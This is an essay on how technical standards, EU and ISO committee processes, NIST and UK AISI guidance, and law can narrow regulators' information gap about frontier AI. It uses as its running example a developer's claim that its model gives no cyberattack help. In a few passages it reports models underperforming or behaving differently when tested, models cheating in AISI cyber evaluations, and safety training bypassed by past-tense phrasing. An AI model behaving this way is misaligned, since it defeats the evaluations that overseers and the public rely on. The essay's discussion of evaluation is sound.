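# Technical standards as a source of information for regulators of frontier AI

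## The information gap and what a technical standard can do about it

Technical standards for frontier AI are agreed documents that set common terms, procedures and tests for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Industries have long used standards to make parts fit together and to keep products safe. Standards can also give regulators information, because a regulator learns more from a company that uses a known test method and reporting format than from one that uses its own.

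"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the systems built on them, so what qualifies changes every few months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier AI if its results on a wide range of benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) trail the best by no more than one year. Few organisations can build one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator therefore cannot train its own copy to check what a developer says, and it depends on the developer for most of what it knows. The information gap is what the regulator needs to know but does not.

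### What a regulator needs to know

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for at least mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with legal protection for employees who blow the whistle. Regulators need this information before a dangerous system exists, or at least before its developer releases it or develops it further. Otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

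That list comes from people who want governments to be able to stop things. A lighter regime could manage with less information, but it would still depend on companies to provide it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains this choice by an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to supply the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it, an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up as "trust but verify".

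### One claim and three gaps

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model gives attackers no meaningful help with cyberattacks. This hypothetical claim will serve as the example throughout. The concern behind it is real. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

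The regulator can do very little with the sentence, first because its terms are unclear. "Our model" might mean the product with its safeguards on, or the version that complies with any request, which companies often keep for internal research. "Attackers" might be teenagers or a military unit. "Help" needs a point of comparison, such as a search engine or last year's model, and "meaningful" is a judgement that the developer has made without showing how. Even if the terms were defined, the regulator would still lack several kinds of information, which need different remedies.

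Some of the information regulators lack is already held by the developer, which knows what its model scored, which version it tested, and whether it has caught a customer using the model to break into a network. These are *undisclosed facts*. Bengio and colleagues include the training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do). Companies have decent reasons for not disclosing such facts, such as trade secrets and security, though silence can also hide bad practice. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that user reports, outside research and the press provide information about public products but not about internal ones. They describe a circular problem in which a regulator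 needs information to oversee developers and needs oversight to get that information. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, require developers to file confidential risk summaries. On Kwon and Casper's reading in January 2026, neither law requires them to file the underlying evaluation data, so a summary could contain little more than the sentence about cyberattacks.

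Even if the developer hands over its test scores and they are low, a regulator who did not observe the tests cannot tell whether the model is bad at hacking or the testers did not try very hard. They might, for example, have given it only one attempt at each task, or no hacking tools. This is *unobserved conduct*, which for Kwon and Casper also includes whether a company follows its own stated safety protocols. It matters even when nobody acts in bad faith. Bengio and colleagues describe evaluation practice as often opaque and inconsistent, with ad hoc procedures and unvalidated metrics. They also observe that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. That pressure gives a regulator good reason to discount a reassuring score.

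Other facts about a model, here called *unknown behaviour*, are not known to anyone, including its developer. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and computer scientists cannot yet give the quantified assurance that mature safety-critical industries often have to give. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models also perform worse in tests than elsewhere, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A careful and candid developer could therefore still be wrong about cyberattacks, and might find out only when someone connects the model to tools that no tester had thought of.

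*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that a legal duty to disclose would not be enough to close the information gap. As systems grow more capable, the main obstacle shifts from proprietary secrecy, which disclosure can in principle remove, to the distance between what a system can do and what its overseers can assess. On this argument, a regulator cannot measure a system's cognitive abilities the way an arms inspector counts centrifuges, and redesigning the regulator would not change that. This seems right about unknown behaviour, and it limits what any document can achieve. The argument is much weaker for undisclosed facts and unobserved conduct, because somebody already has that information. How much standards can do for a regulator depends a good deal on how the information gap divides between these kinds of ignorance, which no one has measured.

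### What a technical standard is

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports broad agreement that standards matter for frontier safety, but also a frequent lack of clarity about what "standard" means. The formal definition is in ISO/IEC Guide 2, a general vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2004) published with its electrical counterpart, the IEC, and still lists as confirmed. The definition also appears in the IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia (*standard*, 2013). Under this definition, a standard is a document meant for repeated use that sets out rules, guidance or characteristics for some activity or its results. Its drafters must reach consensus on the text, and a recognised body must approve it. A note adds that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience.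 This is hard to meet for frontier AI because much of the science has not consolidated.

A law differs from a technical standard in who makes it and whether it is binding. In HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, the glossary of the Croatian standards institute, a regulation contains binding rules and comes from an authority. A standard is voluntary until a law or contract makes it binding, though a regulation may adopt a standard's content or refer to it. Laws and standards also differ in how detailed they are. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, to evaluate them by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain, which in effect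 leaves providers to define it. A regulator learns almost nothing from a developer's statement that it tested for cyber risk by a state-of-the-art protocol. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a robustness requirement needs test suites, fault models and acceptance criteria that someone else can reproduce.

Technical standards can be very detailed. The American standard for children's car booster seats runs to more than 18,000 words and prescribes the temperature at which testers wash the dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C), according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). That document is also binding federal law, so the line between standard and regulation is not always clear.

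A technical specification, in the Guide 2 vocabulary that HZN's glossary follows, "prescribes technical requirements to be fulfilled by a product, process or service". It should also indicate, where appropriate, how to determine whether those requirements are met. It may be a standard, part of one, or neither. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts, mainly about fairness in language models, and concluded in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that AI standards should set rules and processes while specifications supply the exact tests. A shipping container doesn't need a separate specification, because a standard that gives dimensions and performance requirements is enough to build and test one. AI testing methods change too quickly for a standard alone to be enough. A standard might therefore require a developer to evaluate its model for cyber risk before release, and a separate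 specification, written faster and by a smaller group, would name the tasks to use that year. Most of what the regulator wants to know about cyberattacks would then come from the specification.

The document that regulators of frontier AI most often have is the company's own safety policy. By Bengio and colleagues' count, twelve companies published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025, each describing how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Some of these frameworks may be better than any standard a committee would agree on, but each company writes its own and can rewrite it. Where a company chooses both the test and the pass mark, a regulator cannot compare its results with a competitor's.

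### The kinds of standard, and which gap each can narrow

Guide 2 and the glossaries that follow it sort standards by what they regulate, and the categories fit AI reasonably well. Vocabulary standards define terms. ISO/IEC 22989 does this for AI, and its committee is adding terms for advanced systems. Management standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk, set out how an organisation should run a process. A test-method standard, as defined in Electropedia's *testing standard* (2013), covers the method itself and sometimes sampling, statistics and the order of tests. HZN's *Types of standards* calls the disclosure format a "standard on data to be provided", which lists characteristics for which a supplier or a purchaser must state values. A performance threshold is a requirement that the product itself has to meet, and it would usually be part of a product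 standard.

Applied to the claim about cyberattacks, they would add the following.

| Kind of standard | What the regulator would learn | Gap it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What "attacker", "help" and "model" cover, and whether the tested version had its safeguards on | Undisclosed facts, by making answers comparable |
| Management process | Who tested the model, at what stage, and who could hold back a release because of the result | Unobserved conduct |
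| Test method | Which tasks the model faced, with what tools and how many attempts, and how certain the score is | Unobserved conduct; unknown behaviour, within the tested conditions |
| Disclosure format | The scores themselves, the failed runs, known misuse, and changes since the last report | Undisclosed facts |
| Performance threshold | The result at which help counts as "meaningful" | None directly; it takes the judgement away from the developer |

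A management standard is the easiest of these to write, because it can stay general while the technology changes, and Roberts and Ziosi think the traditional standards bodies should concentrate on documents of this sort. But our developer could follow one faithfully, with a named risk officer and a signed record of every meeting, and still run a weak test. A standard is more informative when it covers the test itself. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* mentions adversarial testing by a team that is organisationally independent of the developers, and tamper-proof logs for safety-relevant functions. Logs of the test runs would give an inspector something to examine afterwards, which is about as close as a standard can bring a regulator to observing the test directly.

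Only a test method produces information that nobody had before. A developer that has never measured whether novices get further into a network with the model than without it cannot report the answer on a form, but it will have an answer if a standard calls for the experiment and it runs it. The results cover only what the testers tried. Bengio and colleagues mention that researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense, the kind of attack a test designer does not think of until somebody has used it.

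Of the five, a disclosure format may well be the most useful for undisclosed facts, though it looks the most modest. A developer that reports without a set format can leave out an unfavorable run without lying. If a form has lines for the number of attempts and for failed safeguards, the developer can only omit that information by leaving a visible blank or making a false statement. A common format also lets the regulator compare developers with each other and new models with those from the year before.

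Thresholds are the hardest to agree on. What counts as "meaningful" help with a cyberattack is partly a technical matter and partly a judgment about how much risk the public should bear. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted whether industry-led bodies have the legitimacy to make that kind of judgment. Drafters can avoid the problem by leaving the number out. The Institute cites a European work item on the characteristics of trustworthy AI that was to offer only "example metrics". A regulator using such a standard would know how to read the developer's score but would still have to decide whether it was too high.

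### The early case for AI standards

The argument for using standards in this field predates the current generation of models and did not begin with regulators. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, wrote mainly about competition between laboratories and between states. He expected standards to spread safe practices and make development more efficient. He also thought that full openness between rival laboratories could be dangerous, but that a credible public commitment to a standard would reveal part of how a laboratory works and give its rivals some reason to trust it. He acknowledged that market forces would not lead companies to adopt standards for fundamental research, and that the leading AI laboratories that shared his concerns were absent from the standards committees.

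O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call on the Effective Altruism Forum while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and linked it to regulation. Lawmakers often cite an existing private standard instead of writing technical rules themselves, so if nobody has turned good safety practice into a standard by then, they will have no good standard to cite. They conceded that this route favours uniformity over experiment and raises the risk of industry capture, in which the regulated firms steer the rules. Cihon replied in the comments that standards have difficulty influencing the vanguard, because they normally spread good practice from the leading firms to everybody else. The vanguard developers are the ones a frontier regulator most needs information from, and a standard based on their existing practices would risk covering only what they had already chosen to measure.

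## How standards bodies write AI standards, and how long it takes

Standards reach the leading developers late partly because of how committees write them. The two committees that matter most for AI are ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, and JTC 21, its European counterpart. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in 2021, and it writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, and JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

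JTC 21's work for the AI Act mainly concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and border control, rather than the frontier models that Article 55 covers. It is still a well-documented case of a formal committee trying to keep up with AI.

### From proposal to publication

Work on a standard starts with a proposal, which the committee must approve before drafting begins. Some proposals respond to a market need. JTC 21 also writes standards at the request of the European Commission, which sent CEN and CENELEC a formal request (M/593) for standards to support the AI Act.

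A working group of experts then writes the text. JTC 21 has separate groups for quality and risk management, for engineering questions such as data and bias, and for cybersecurity. A text typically passes through a working draft and a committee draft, and the experts argue over it clause by clause. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to help outsiders follow this work. It reports that by November 2025 the risk-management group had dealt with requests to reconsider its definitions and its requirements for a risk management system, but was still working through requests about the process. The committee may also hold a ballot on a draft. It did so for two drafts in June 2025, and the experts then held meetings to resolve what CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes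 as a substantial number of comments.

Standards bodies aim for consensus throughout the process. ISO and IEC use the term to mean general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. It doesn't require unanimity, but a determined group of objectors can delay a text for a long time.

Countries take part through their national standards bodies. Each body has a national committee that follows the work, forms a position and votes. Luxembourg's has 28 delegates and covers both SC 42 and JTC 21. SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi. ISO and the IEC give each country one vote, however many experts it sends. In Europe, four organisations that represent wider interests can comment on drafts but not vote: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and SBS for small businesses. Officials call them the "Annex III organisations".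 Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains the label in the context of a set of cybersecurity standards.

Once a European draft is ready, the committee sends it for public enquiry, in which the national members collect comments in their own countries and vote. The international equivalent is a three-month ballot on a "Draft International Standard". ISO registered a draft on AI system logging on 17 September 2025, but the ballot was not due to open until 18 November because of translation.

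EN 18286, a standard on quality management and the first to support the AI Act, went through the later stages in 2025 and 2026. Its working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025. The enquiry began on 30 October, according to the stage log in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and was due to close on 22 January 2026. The German standards body, DIN, did not publish the draft for German readers until 20 February. Its *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a comment period up to 20 April and a price from €149.80. On those dates, a German who waited for the national edition would have paid for the draft and commented after the European deadline.

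After an enquiry, the working group normally reviews the comments and amends the draft, and the national members accept or reject the finished text in a Formal Vote. For EN 18286, a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC announced the standard's publication on 30 July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A European standard gets its legal weight when the Commission references it in the EU's Official Journal, and the reference to EN 18286 took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Nearly a year passed between the opening of the enquiry and the reference taking effect, although the drafters had already agreed on the text when the enquiry opened.

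Revisions to a standard go back through the committee. SC 42 published its AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. In November 2025, ETUC still listed an amendment to cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as a future project.

### Who is missing from the room

One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the standards-writing process, which is about as long as the quickest ISO standards take to write. Civil society groups, smaller companies and countries of the Global South often lack the time or money to take part, and delegations from the Global South often abstain in votes.

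Some leading AI developers are also missing from the committees, as they were when Cihon wrote in 2019. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. Such companies have less reason to attend than the builders of the internet had, because language models, unlike networked computers, can work without a common standard. The committees therefore lack some of the people who run the newest tests.

It is also hard to find out afterwards who wrote which parts of a standard. ETUC notes that projects under way are confidential, and Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes standards or helps draft them. In the summer of 2025, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in AI standards. In November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman,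 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A regulator may be unable to tell whether a clause reflects wide experience or one company's habits.

### The European delay and the October 2025 shortcut

In April 2025 CEN and CENELEC said that the AI Act standards were behind schedule and would probably be ready in 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025). According to that month's edition of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), drafts were still expected to enter public consultation one after another over the summer. The quality-management draft did not enter consultation until the end of October.

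In slides for the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC attributed the slow progress to the time it takes to build consensus and to the many experts on the committee who had never drafted a standard. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that people who could not attend regularly joined late and reopened questions on which the others had nearly agreed. Wider participation, which the process needs for its legitimacy, therefore slowed it down. A commentary on the Substack adamleonsmith also cites the complexity of the standards, a tight timetable and the limited resources of the standards bodies.

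The delay led to a change in the law. The "Digital Omnibus on AI", an amending regulation that became applicable on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, one purpose was to allow time for the standards. Regulators will therefore wait longer for any information those duties produce.

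The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the programme, had tried to speed up the work in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September they stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. At a meeting on 14–16 October they adopted the further measures set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. If the enquiry vote on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a Formal Vote. They wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

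When CEN and CENELEC skip the Formal Vote, the delay in dealing with comments probably matters more than the loss of the vote. The committee deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it starts work on straight after publication. Normally, a national body that likes most of a draft but objects to one clause could vote yes and expect the working group to look at the clause before the text became final. Under the exception, it has to vote against the whole draft or accept the clause until the next version, and companies may be relying on that clause in the meantime.

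Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported that the decision quickly met strong opposition from specialists involved in the work, and that critics thought it broke the bodies' own rules. A day later, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), the leaders of several of the standards asked to return to the usual process. The law firm CMS reported that committee members had warned of serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was temporary, that every draft would still go to its working group and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. According to ETUC, the chair of JTC 21 drew up a plan for carrying out the decision that took account of the experts' concerns.

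The shortcut had produced little by July 2026, when Portail Qualité still listed the drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment as in development. Some were still being reorganized. In November 2025, JTC 21 had just approved new scopes for a two-part standard on trustworthiness, with logging, transparency and human oversight together in the first part. By July, each of those subjects had its own part. The shortcut also did little to speed up EN 18286, the one finished standard. Its working group had agreed on the text by the day the Technical Boards began their October meeting, and judging by the stage log, it seems to have gone to a final vote anyway.

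### What 50 interviews found

Roberts and Ziosi asked whether formal standards bodies should attempt this kind of work for frontier AI at all. They chose a varied group of 50 interviewees: people who write standards, people from rival bodies such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who have to use the results. They included the last two groups as a check, because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. They relied on interviews because so little of the process is public, and no public dataset records who has adopted which standard.

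The study reports that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and that companies mostly don't adopt the international standards on AI. Companies are starting to use the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, but interviewees called it an exception. Part of the reason for low adoption is that consortia and government institutes publish documents that do much the same job as standards, and companies feel overwhelmed by the choice. Interviewees thought that legal backing or certification could raise adoption, but a certificate for a language model may lose its value soon after the auditor issues it, because the model keeps changing. The adoption finding rests on insiders' observations, and nobody has counted how many companies use the standards.

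Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should handle "trailing-edge" matters, meaning established problems on which good practice exists, and leave "leading-edge" methods to faster institutions that act as their partners. They prefer this to two alternatives. The first is for newer organisations to replace the formal bodies altogether, as happened with internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards to connect their products, while AI developers have little commercial reason to agree on strict safety rules, and the formal bodies already have links to governments and certification. The second is for the formal bodies to use their own faster procedures, such as approving an outside organisation's finished document as an ISO/IEC "Publicly Available Specification". Roberts and Ziosi think these procedures are still too slow for AI, and that lighter scrutiny makes it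 easier for companies to get their way.

The paper's case study was fairness, which is unusually hard to standardise because countries disagree about what is fair. One interviewee said that a system built to an American rule of thumb on hiring rates would be illegal to deploy in Britain. A committee might agree more quickly on a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, which raises fewer such disagreements, but the test would also go out of date sooner. The paper doesn't claim that its case is representative. For the tests that frontier regulators care about, disagreement over values may be less of a problem than the fairness case suggests, and keeping standards up to date may be more of one.

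### Drafting time against model releases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, keeps a public list of its work that shows roughly when new frontier models appeared. The models in the table come from that list, except for Gemini 4 Argon. A British minister named it in October 2026 as one AISI was evaluating, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

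| Period | Progress of EN 18286 | Models AISI was testing or reporting on |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2025 | Working group agrees on the text; enquiry opens | Claude Sonnet 4.5, pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 |
| January–May 2026 | Enquiry closes; approval still to come | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 |
| June–July 2026 | Approval and publication | Kimi K3 |
| September–October 2026 | Reference in the Official Journal | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon |

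Drafting this slow can work for a quality-management standard, but not for a test of hacking ability. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. If a committee had chosen that simulation the previous autumn as a task beyond any model, it would probably have had to start again before the Formal Vote.

AISI also reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. If "a few" means four, task length would grow about 23-fold during the 18 months of ISO's quickest timetable, and about 500-fold over 36 months. The second figure isn't a forecast, but it shows why a committee can't set a test's difficulty at the start of a project and expect it to be right at the end.

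SC 42 has a project close to what a frontier regulator would want. Its series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, includes a part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. That part was under development in November 2025, when two more general parts were close to publication. Portail Qualité still listed the series as in development in July 2026.

### The faster producers

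The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to shorten the formal route by doing the early work itself. In March 2025 it launched a pilot project for "zero drafts", which are preliminary standards written with public input. According to *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025), from the American standards federation ANSI, NIST publishes a concept paper, collects views, writes a draft, revises it after more comments and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a formal standard. NIST aims to include people who would never join a committee and to give the committee a well-developed draft.

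NIST's zero drafts project has not been fast so far. NIST released its first full draft, on public documentation of AI models and datasets, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). The first comment period thus ended 18 months after the project's launch, with more rounds to come before a standards body receives the text. If the committee then followed ISO's shortest timetable, the standard would appear more than three years after the project began. A good draft may save the committee some of that time, but this has not yet been tested. The other pilot topic is testing and evaluation, for which NIST plans a general framework that it says will not focus on specific methods, so a developer could follow it and still choose its own tasks for testing hacking ability.

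NIST's own AI centre, CAISI, works faster. It tests frontier models and writes voluntary guidance, including NIST AI 800-2 on evaluation. It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, when the government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its official language. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that by October the centre and two security agencies had published ten voluntary practices on the subject, with feedback from a task group of NIST's industry and research consortium. This took five months, less than the time between the enquiry and the final approval of EN 18286.

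In Britain, AISI wants to do something similar for development practice as a whole. Its plan, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out which technical practices developers most urgently need and how AISI will work with industry and others to write them. Unlike any committee, AISI tests models itself and can put what it learns into guidance within weeks. In July 2026, it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That finding would be useful to anyone writing test instructions, but a committee whose draft was already out for enquiry would have had trouble adding it. However, AISI sees unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so its guidance depends partly on the goodwill of the companies it is guiding.

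The companies also write guidance. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading developers, describes how they test for dangerous abilities, drawing mainly on its members' practices. In one method, novices attempt a simulated attack with and without the model, and their success is compared. The developer's claim about cyberattacks lacked that comparison, so the report contains what a specification would need, but it is still far from being one. The Forum calls it a snapshot, expects its benchmarks to change quickly, and accepts that any method that rigorously links evidence to a conclusion about safety may be equally valid. A regulator could use the report to judge whether a developer's approach was reasonable, but not to compare two developers that used different methods.

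MLCommons, an engineering consortium, produces benchmarks for performance and safety. Roberts and Ziosi give these as an example of a specification that could support a formal standard. MLCommons has a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC committees on AI. The government institutes do more of the work on frontier evaluations, but they seemed to Roberts and Ziosi to have only weak ties with those committees.

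### What the speed costs

The faster producers among these consult fewer people. CAISSI's guidance took five months and had feedback from one task group, and the Forum drew mainly on its own members. NIST's zero drafts are open to comments from anyone and have taken far longer. These few cases can't prove a rule, but the October 2025 decision also fits the pattern, since CEN and CENELEC hoped to save time by having fewer people draft and by postponing the comments.

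This is a problem for Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour. They would give the test specification, the most informative document for a regulator, to the institutions with the least outside scrutiny, and leave the general documents to the formal bodies, which hold enquiries and national votes. One could object that formal scrutiny is less valuable than it looks when the drafts are confidential and some of the leading developers don't take part, and that a test finished too late to be used protects no one. Both points are fair, and they are reasons to open the faster institutions' work to more reviewers. NIST's public comment rounds suggest how to do this, and how much time it would add.

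A single test method can also contain both settled and unsettled parts. The hacking tasks will change every few months, but the requirement to report how many attempts and how much computing power the model was allowed need not change. Both affect the result a good deal. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A formal committee such as SC 42 could write the reporting rule now and leave the choice of tasks to a short-lived specification, which would be more useful than writing another management standard.

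Somebody would still have to decide which specification counts. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for AISI's tests while objecting that the British institute and its American counterpart used different methods. The complaint is self-interested, but a regulator has the same problem when two institutes test one model in different ways and get different results. A formal standard could name the specification and the edition that a developer must use. To write one, the committees would need much closer contact with the institutes than Roberts and Ziosi found.

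## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Even a formal standard that named the right test and the right edition would be voluntary, so a developer could ignore it, or follow it and keep the results private. A regulator will learn little from the standard unless the developer has a reason to comply and an authority has a right to see the records. A legislature can provide both, and a customer or a court can provide each in part.

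### Laws, contracts and courts

A law can make a standard compulsory by citing it. American agencies call this incorporation by reference. The agency names a private document in its regulation, and the document then binds firms as if the agency had written it. Under federal rules, only the edition the agency approved is binding, so a revised edition has no force until the agency amends the regulation. This stops a private committee from changing the law on its own, but it would work badly for tests of a model's hacking ability, which need new tasks every few months. A law can also refer to standards much more loosely. California's SB 53 names no specific standards but requires developers to describe how they take account of national and international ones.

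European product law mostly works by presumption of conformity. The law states a requirement in general terms, and if a firm follows a harmonised standard that covers the requirement, authorities must presume that the firm meets it. The firm may use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets the requirement.

Governments can also make a standard binding through purchase contracts. A ministry buying a model could require the developer to test it to a named standard and hand over the report. In the EU, procurement law would also require the ministry to accept equivalent standards. The ministry would then have evidence for the claim that the model gives attackers no meaningful help. But other authorities might never see the report, and a developer that disliked the terms could sell to other customers.

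In American negligence law, a standard can serve as evidence of what reasonable care required, but following one doesn't settle the case. The classic decision is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale because they had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals court still found the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Suppose hackers used our developer's model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sued the developer. If a published standard called for comparing novices with and without the model, and the developer had skipped that comparison, it would have to explain why. The court could also order it to produce its internal test results. A regulator would learn of those results only after the damage, and perhaps not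 at all if the parties settled.

Under Texas's 2025 AI law, a firm that discovers its own violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

### The European route

The European route begins with a request from the Commission. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI, due by April 2025. When they missed that deadline, the Commission revised the request and extended it to August 2025, which they also missed. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, and identifies the legal requirements that the standards should address.

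CEN and CENELEC then draft the text. European Commission officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors" and point out problems early, but they don't write any of the text. After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission assesses whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard maps each legal requirement to the clauses that cover it, and the presumption applies only to those requirements.

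Publication of the reference creates the presumption of conformity. The Commission wrote to the European Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant", but in its public guidance it describes a shift in the burden of proof, so that an authority has to disprove conformity. The guidance is more careful, because an authority with good evidence can still act against a firm that followed the standard. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

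This arrangement is odd given the information gap, because it puts the burden of proof on the authority, which knows less than the firm. It works only if the authority can get the firm's records and if following the standard has led the firm to keep useful ones.

### What EN 18286 lets an authority see

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard to complete this route for the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC, it sets requirements for how providers of AI systems, in any sector, define, implement and maintain a quality management system. The Commission published the standard's reference through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert cites from EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, and the standard has had its legal effect since 14 October. Catalogues and commentaries disagree about its legal status, largely because some predate that decision. For example, an iTeh Standards entry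 that records the June 2026 vote still has the label "Not Harmonized".

According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers of high-risk systems who follow the standard are presumed to meet Article 17 of the AI Act. Article 17 requires all providers of high-risk systems to set out their quality management in written policies, procedures and instructions, and lists what these must cover. An inspector could use some of these records as follows.

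| What the provider must document | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Tests before, during and after development, and how often they take place | Whether the provider ran the tests it had planned, and when |
| The technical specifications it applies, and what it does where no harmonised standard covers a requirement | Which edition it used and where it departed from it |
| How it collects, labels, filters and stores data | Whether the data used match the stated procedure |
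| How it monitors the system after sale and reports serious incidents | Whether a known complaint reached the people responsible |
| The responsibilities of managers and staff | Who approved the release |

The AI Act, not the standard, gives authorities access to a provider's documents. The Act requires a provider to keep its quality-management documents for ten years after the system goes on the market and to give an authority, on reasoned request, whatever it needs to check conformity. The standard makes these files more alike across providers, so an inspector who has read one provider's files knows where to look in another's.

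A presumption under Article 17 covers only the management system. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy and robustness, and the standards for those are still in development. The European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies mentioned the presumption only for Articles 9 to 15, so a provider that relies on it for Article 17 has reason to read the October decision closely. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, gives no presumption. The Commission asked for a separate European standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the Act's.

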